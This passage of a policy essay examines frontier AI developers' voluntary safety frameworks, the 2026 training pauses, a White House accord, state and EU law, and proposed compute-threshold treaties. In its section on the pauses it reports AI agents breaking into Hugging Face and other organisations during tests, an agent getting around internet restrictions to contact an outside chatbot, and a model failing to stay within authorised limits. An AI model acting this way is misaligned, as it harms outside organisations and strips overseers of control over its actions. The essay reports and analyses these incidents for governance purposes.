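Anthropic broadened its clause in October 2024, and the others published theirs within the following six months. There was no well-known case of a developer abandoning its safeguards in between, so the sequence does not fit the model in which one developer's defection sets off the next. METR's 2023 advice is a simpler explanation, since it gave every company the same reason to include an escape clause. Such clauses show that a company wants the option of doing less, but not that it has used that option.

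A company can also leave the text alone and read it generously. Gallagher describes three disputes that the Midas Project has documented:

- In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with a "High" rating for cyber capability. Its framework appeared to require safeguards against the model acting on goals of its own. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods, which it had no robust way to measure.
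- Google's framework requires new risk evaluations when an update brings a material increase in performance. An updated version of Gemini 3's Deep Think mode scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1. Google said that its existing evaluations still applied, and later that it had carried out additional ones.
- xAI promised not to release a model that lied more than half the time on a particular test. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9 per cent, and argued that the limit did not apply to coding models.

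All three cases fit the pattern of vague wording and self-reporting, but to different degrees. xAI had set a precise number, so the dispute is about which models the rule covers. Google's case depends partly on which model Deep Think was using, which Gallagher infers from the release of Gemini 3.1 Pro a week later. OpenAI's defence is the most troubling for anyone who relies on such frameworks, because a safeguard that depends on a capability nobody can measure may never take effect.

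### The AI Safety Index

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached their danger thresholds. Some cited conditions about competitors. Reviewers for the institute's AI Safety Index said this had undermined safety frameworks "across the board".

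The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June. A panel of seven, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the governance researcher Robert Trager, graded the companies in six areas. Each member decided how much weight to give each piece of evidence. The institute averaged the members' grades and kept the individual ones confidential. Axios cautions that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several panel members share its concerns.

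The finding is well supported for Anthropic, whose texts anyone can compare, but less clear for the other three companies. In its main recommendations, the institute urges Anthropic and Google DeepMind to reverse their retreat on pausing, but it does not mention such a retreat in those for OpenAI and Meta. The four companies received the four highest grades for their safety frameworks, from B- for Anthropic to C- for Meta. A developer that weakens an ambitious promise can still have a better framework than one that never made such a promise.

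All four answered the institute's survey before the index appeared, so they were not responding to its finding. Axios quotes a response only from Mistral, which received the lowest overall score. Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that publish their model weights and leave customers to add their own safety controls.

### The pauses of 2026

By mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. According to the institute, they would do so only if several well-resourced developers, including some in the United States and China, stopped at the same time on verifiable terms. Within weeks, however, both had stopped some of their work without waiting for other developers.

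In July, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

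A second pause followed in September. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that on 20 September an agent in training got around a restriction on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and then said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reports that OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits.

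Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, the company said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

These decisions count against the view that competition makes unilateral restraint impossible. Both companies lost time, and OpenAI gave up a planned product release. But they lost only a few weeks, far less than the years Karnofsky feared, so the decisions don't show that either company would have kept a promise to stop for years.

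Incidents best explain the timing of the pauses, since most followed a specific failure. Written commitments probably mattered less. Anthropic's conditions for delay concern highly capable models and the position of competitors, not accidents during tests. Version 3.1 of its policy had confirmed in April that it could pause whenever it saw fit, so its decision to pause was probably discretionary. OpenAI's framework may have had more influence. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) reports that on 7 August the company said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the framework's "Critical" level, and that it paused internal work on the model where that work did not meet stricter controls. This pause also followed the Hugging Face attack, so the framework may have shaped the response without causing it.

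The effect of public pressure is hard to separate from the effect of the incidents themselves. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible, so OpenAI could not respond in private. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of internal caution, because the company acted on test results that outsiders had not seen, though it also had good reason to fear another public failure.

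Anthropic's 2023 policy was meant to stop training when a test gave warning, before a model could do serious harm. Most of the 2026 pauses came after agents had broken into other organisations' systems or escaped their restrictions. OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident in its additional safeguards, which leaves that judgement to the company.

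## The policy record: developer pledges, legislation and parallel agreements on AI

After the incidents of 2026, the White House and Congress took up developers' promises. On 29 September President Trump and leaders of six companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The Tom's Hardware article *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia.

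### Four layers of control

The accord is only 308 words long, according to the news site KSL. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes its four "layers of controls and audits", under which each company promises to:

1. monitor its models during training and use, particularly for dangerous cyber, biological and chemical capabilities, and make sure that they do not break into other systems;
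2. give an internal team the power to check that this monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems;
3. have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the same controls;
4. appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and see that the company acts on them.

The four layers specify who must check the controls, but not how good the controls must be. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Suppose one company spends 500 hours testing whether a model will hack other systems, and another spends 20. Both have complied with the accord if their auditors confirm that the planned tests took place. The accord is therefore a set of pledges in a common format, much like NDCs. None of the layers requires a company to publish its auditor's findings.

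No law or regulator backs the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". At a Senate hearing the next day, Senator Richard Blumenthal replied that companies could simply choose to stop being "morally bound" (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). KSL reports that the White House gave no direct answer when journalists asked how the government would monitor the companies.

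The accord became somewhat more specific in December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. They also committed to minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, though these are "internal" standards, and will "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same date. The dates matter because outsiders can see whether a company has hired an auditor, and the Seoul deadline did prompt several companies to publish frameworks.

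Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission, told KSL that the accord lacks the specific guidelines for tests and transparency reports in the Biden-era commitments, and that self-regulation has consistently failed. The accord does lack those guidelines, but the scores that Wang and colleagues gave the 2023 White House commitments do not fully support her second claim, because they varied widely between companies and promises. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, though one that leaves other questions open.

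### Do the companies gain leverage over the law?

The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Critics can reasonably read this as an attempt to set the starting point for legislation. If Congress later legislates, it will already have a structure that the largest developers have accepted and paid for, and that lets them choose their own tests and auditors.

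A pledge can also make a strict law harder to pass. Suppose safety rules range from 0 (none) to 10, and the senator with the deciding vote prefers 5 and supports whichever outcome is closer to it. If developers do nothing, the alternative to a bill is 0, and the senator will vote for any bill up to 10. If a pledge raises actual practice to 3, the senator will accept only bills between 3 and 7. The pledge improves safety but also rules out the strictest laws. This effect lasts only while the senator expects the companies to keep their word. If practice seems likely to slip back to 1, bills of up to 9 become acceptable again.

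There is little sign that the accord had this effect in September, because Congress was not close to passing anything. On the morning of the signing, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election. Two days later, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reported that a Republican objection had blocked an AI safety bill by Senator Mark Warner. Trump had also repeatedly rejected new regulation. Before they signed, the developers already had the comfortable option of carrying on without a federal law.

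In the companies' defence, several of their leaders had called for government regulation before the accord, as MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* notes. This suggests that they were not trying to avoid it. Senator Josh Hawley replied that the same executives also supported an exemption from antitrust law and a role in writing the rules. "No to them writing the regulations," he said. Both points can be true, since a company may sincerely want a law and also want it to suit its interests. A better test of the companies' intentions would be whether they support a bill whose content they did not choose.

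Hawley's own proposal is of that kind. It would make developers liable for harm done by agents they had designed recklessly, and users liable for deploying agents recklessly. Congress could pass it without borrowing anything from the accord. But a court deciding whether a developer was reckless may look at industry practice, and the developer could then use the four layers as a convenient defence.

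The six signatories also disagree with each other. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called for slower development, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang called such fears a "distraction", according to Tom's Hardware. Any text both would sign had to be modest, as in van Elteren and Kleshnina's model of consensus, where the least willing member sets the limit. Trump also had to accept the text, and the government may have wanted nothing stronger, so its weakness does not by itself show that the companies outmanoeuvred the government. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

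OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies attended an August meeting at the White House. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the resulting rules stayed private and that smaller labs were unhappy. If Congress extended the four layers to all developers, the burden would be heavier for smaller ones. An audit that costs $5 million is 0.01 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion a year and 10 per cent for one that earns $50 million.

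The accord may matter more in the next Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, and that their plans for AI are still unclear. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. A federal law will therefore need some Republican votes in the Senate, and many more if Trump vetoes it. The senator in the example, who wants moderate rules and may think the accord already provides them, could well decide the outcome.

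The developers seem to have leverage so far, but most of it comes from a deadlocked Congress and a sympathetic president. The accord could add to their leverage later.

### How a law takes over a pledge

Legislators can make a promise legally binding without writing it themselves. California did this with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must each publish a frontier safety framework and comply with it.

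The developer still decides what the framework contains, within a list of topics such as thresholds, safeguards and security. It may also change the framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days if the change is material. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the revisions that lowered Google DeepMind's and xAI's scores, and California would now require one. If a developer breaks its own framework, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

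SB 53 therefore deals with non-performance and unexplained revision, but gives developers a new reason to write cautiously. A company that writes "we will consider testing" instead of "we will test every model for cyber capabilities before release" has made a promise that is nearly impossible to violate. A company can also keep its legal and voluntary promises separate. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53, and later removed the pause commitment from its Responsible Scaling Policy, less than two months after the law took effect.

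The law does change who decides what a vague promise means. OpenAI interpreted its own ambiguous wording in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, but a judge would interpret the wording if a similar dispute reached a California court.

The European Union gives companies less discretion. Its AI Act imposes duties on every developer that sells general-purpose models in the Union, with extra duties for developers of the most powerful models. The July 2025 code of practice describes one way to fulfil these duties. Independent experts drafted it after consulting companies, researchers and campaigners. A company that signs the chapter on safety and security must write a framework, assess severe risks and report to the Commission's AI Office. The company still sets its own limits on acceptable risk but must justify them to the office.

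A signatory can revise its framework or leave the code, but only the Union can change the duties in the AI Act. Meta refused to sign the code and is still subject to those duties. For breaches, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the maximum for a developer with annual revenue of €20 billion is €600 million. A company can avoid the duties by withdrawing its models from the European market, but this costs far more than declining to sign a pledge.

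Illinois SB 315 addresses a different weakness by requiring independent audits. A company that dismisses its auditor under the White House accord breaks only a promise, but a company that refused an audit required by statute would be breaking the law, and only the legislature could remove that requirement. The audit's value still depends on the standard the auditor applies, because an auditor who only checks a developer against its own framework will pass one that promised little and did it. Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, also warned in KSL that outside evaluators hired by companies can come under undue pressure.

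Existing law can sometimes apply to a pledge too. American consumer law prohibits deceptive business practices, so a company that advertises safeguards it doesn't have takes a legal risk even if the promise was voluntary. KSL reports that, after the accord, the Federal Trade Commission announced an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies over dangers to consumers.

State AI laws may not last. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order aimed at blocking state regulation of AI. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but a federal statute could override it. If Congress turned the four layers into law and pre-empted state laws, developers might end up with weaker duties than California already imposes. But Lau and colleagues expect that the states may move faster than Congress, since Democrats took full control of six more states in November.

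### Parallel instruments

Developers and governments have made several sets of promises about the same risks. The table compares the main ones.

| Instrument | Members | Main duties for companies | Legal penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20, from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East | Publish a framework with risk thresholds, and stop if risks cannot be kept below them | None |
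| Chinese AI safety commitments, December 2024 | 17 Chinese companies at first, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu | Set up safety teams, test models, protect data, disclose more | None |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Developers that choose to sign, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral | Write a framework, assess severe risks, report to the AI Office | Fines under the AI Act |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia | Internal controls, an internal team, an external auditor, a board committee | None |
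| Leaders' declaration at the UN, September 2026 | National leaders | None directly | None for companies |

In a smaller arrangement, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let a centre in the US Commerce Department evaluate early versions of their models, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

Membership overlaps heavily among the Western developers. All six companies in the White House accord had signed the Seoul commitments, and four of them (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI) had signed the safety chapter of the EU code by August 2025. Most of the companies in the Chinese commitments have joined none of the other agreements, though Zhipu also signed at Seoul. After American executives called for slower development, Chinese state media remarked that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global", according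 to Tom's Hardware.

The instruments differ less in their duties than in their membership. All four company instruments involve testing models for dangerous capabilities and making someone inside the company responsible for safety. A developer can use much of the same work to satisfy the Seoul commitments, the EU code and SB 53. Chinese companies made promises about testing and disclosure in terms similar to those in Western documents. This is evidence of convergence, but it is easy to agree on broad promises, and two companies that both promise to "test" may do very different things.

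The risk to the regime is in what each new instrument omits. None of the accord's four layers includes anything like the Seoul promise to stop if the risks are too high. A company could carry out all four, cite the president's signature, and let the older commitment lapse. Nobody has formally withdrawn the Seoul text, so it and the accord both remain in place, and companies can choose which one to talk about.

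By Biermann and colleagues' criteria, this looks closest to cooperative fragmentation, with compatible norms, loose links and no core institution. Pledging has made fragmentation easier, since anyone can draft a short text and collect signatures within weeks. But rivalry between the United States and China would divide the regime under any method. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews work by researchers who warn that treaties can fragment the regime too. Villalobos and Maas, for example, think separate treaties on separate AI issues would do so, and prefer one framework convention with later protocols, like the UN climate convention. Other researchers in the review consider any treaty unrealistic for now and would rather strengthen the links between existing initiatives.

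### A treaty with a shared compute threshold

Scholefield and colleagues propose what they call a conditional AI safety treaty. Its starting point is the amount of computation, or compute, that a developer uses to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations. More compute tends to produce a more capable model, and inspectors can trace the chips. Any developer that went above an agreed threshold would have the same obligations, whatever it had promised. The proposal would work as follows:

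1. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models, set the threshold and decide how to calculate it.
2. Cloud providers identify their customers and report how much compute they use, and governments track chips through sales records, customs data and inspections.
3. Above the threshold, public evaluators test the model at intervals during development, with access to its inner workings. Accredited private auditors check the developer's security and risk management.
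4. If the institutes conclude that a model poses an unacceptable risk, the government responsible has to make sure that development pauses.

Under the treaty, development stops only if the evaluators are not satisfied, which makes the treaty less drastic than a permanent limit. It also moves the decision to pause from the company to a public body. Both the United States and China would need to join. Ideally, the treaty would also cover military models, which no company pledge in the table covers.

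The proposal is principle-based in deciding whom the duties cover, but less so in deciding when to pause. "Unacceptable" risk has no agreed definition, and Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to make tests valid, reliable and comprehensive. A model that does poorly on a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that does well may still be unable to help anyone build a weapon. National institutes may be the only bodies with the security clearance to examine their own country's models. If so, each government would have to trust its rival's institute to stop its rival's developers. Scholefield and colleagues suggest international inspections to reduce suspicion, but inspectors could check chips and buildings more easily than a judgement about risk.

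#### Agreeing on the number

Even supporters of a treaty disagree about the compute threshold. Scholefield and colleagues cite proposals of 10²¹ FLOP from Miotti and Wasil, 10²³ from Bilge, 10²⁴ from Trager and colleagues, and 10²⁵ from the campaign group PauseAI. The highest is 10,000 times the lowest. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ to identify models whose providers have extra duties.

Governments would have reasons to favour different thresholds. If one country's largest model used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and another's used 8 × 10²⁴, a threshold of 10²⁵ would regulate only the first country's developers. The first country would want a lower threshold, and each country could defend its choice on grounds of safety, much as A, B and C could each defend a rule for sharing cuts.

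They would also have to agree on which compute to count. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the main training run and 4 × 10²⁴ in later training. If only the main run counts, the total is below the treaty's 10²⁵ threshold. If both count, the total is 1.2 × 10²⁵ and the treaty applies. There is a similar disagreement about whether to count the compute a model uses to answer questions after release.

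Better algorithms would make a fixed compute threshold obsolete. If developers need only a third as much compute each year to reach the same capability, a threshold of 10²⁵ has to fall to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁴ after two. Miotti and Wasil suggest reviewing it at least annually. Even then, a developer could get three times as much out of the permitted compute just before each annual review. Heim and Koessler would allow for revisions every couple of months, which would cut that gain to about 20 per cent but leave little time for negotiation. To avoid this problem, Scholefield and colleagues would have the safety institutes revise the threshold, but they do not say what happens if the American and Chinese institutes disagree. The Montreal Protocol solved a comparable problem by letting a large majority tighten the schedule for everyone, but neither the United States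 nor China is likely to accept that on AI.

#### Loosening the limit

Parties would also want to know how the restrictions might end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines this question for a stricter agreement in which NATO members and China cap the compute that anyone may use for training. He surveys arms control and environmental treaties, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Paris Agreement and the Montreal Protocol, and finds that none specifies conditions for ending the whole treaty. Most deal only with a state that wants to leave early.

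A good condition for raising the cap would depend on how dangerous AI actually is, but such conditions are hard to verify. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify but unrelated to whether AI has become safe. A council of experts could judge the danger, but governments might disagree with it about which risks matter. Companies with money at stake would also try to satisfy any condition regardless of its purpose. Finke recommends a fixed period, after which an organisation that the parties set up at the start would specify the conditions.

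He would also let a state withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. The figure is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took around that long. If a country outside the agreement began building one, the members would have time to respond. This clause makes joining less risky, but it also gives every major member leverage, because each could threaten to end the agreement by leaving.

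Scholefield and colleagues thought that people might support a treaty only after seeing concrete harm. The incidents of 2026 partly tested this. In the United States they led to hearings, a voluntary accord and a blocked bill, so visible failures have not yet been enough.

### Where the comparison with states fails

Unlike states, which can refuse any climate rule they dislike, companies must obey the law of the countries where they operate. A legislature can therefore replace corporate pledges at any time, which makes them more fragile as bargaining tools and makes the government partly responsible for weak ones. When Anthropic disclosed another incident in October, the White House told KSL that notifying the government and fixing the problem was "not optional", although the accord it had just signed contains no penalty for failing to do either.

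Six companies can also watch one another and respond to a defection more easily than almost 200 states can, which should help conditional cooperation. But competition law limits what they may agree on. Rival companies that agree to slow down may be forming an illegal cartel, whereas states can lawfully promise one another to produce less of something. The signatories of the accord promised to meet regularly about safety standards, which is easier to defend than an agreement on the pace of development. Without the antitrust exemption that Hawley opposes, developers would therefore depend on the government for the kind of reciprocal commitment that states can make by themselves.

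Developers also have no common target. If parties agree to cut 40 units and their pledges total 18, they are 22 short. Climate negotiators can calculate a similar shortfall against the 2°C limit. No comparable figure exists for AI, so nobody can combine the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and calculate how much risk remains. The 27 nations that agreed at Seoul to develop shared risk thresholds could have begun to set one. Until governments agree on such a figure, reviewers can say that a developer broke its promise or promised less than a rival, but not how far the promises together fall short.
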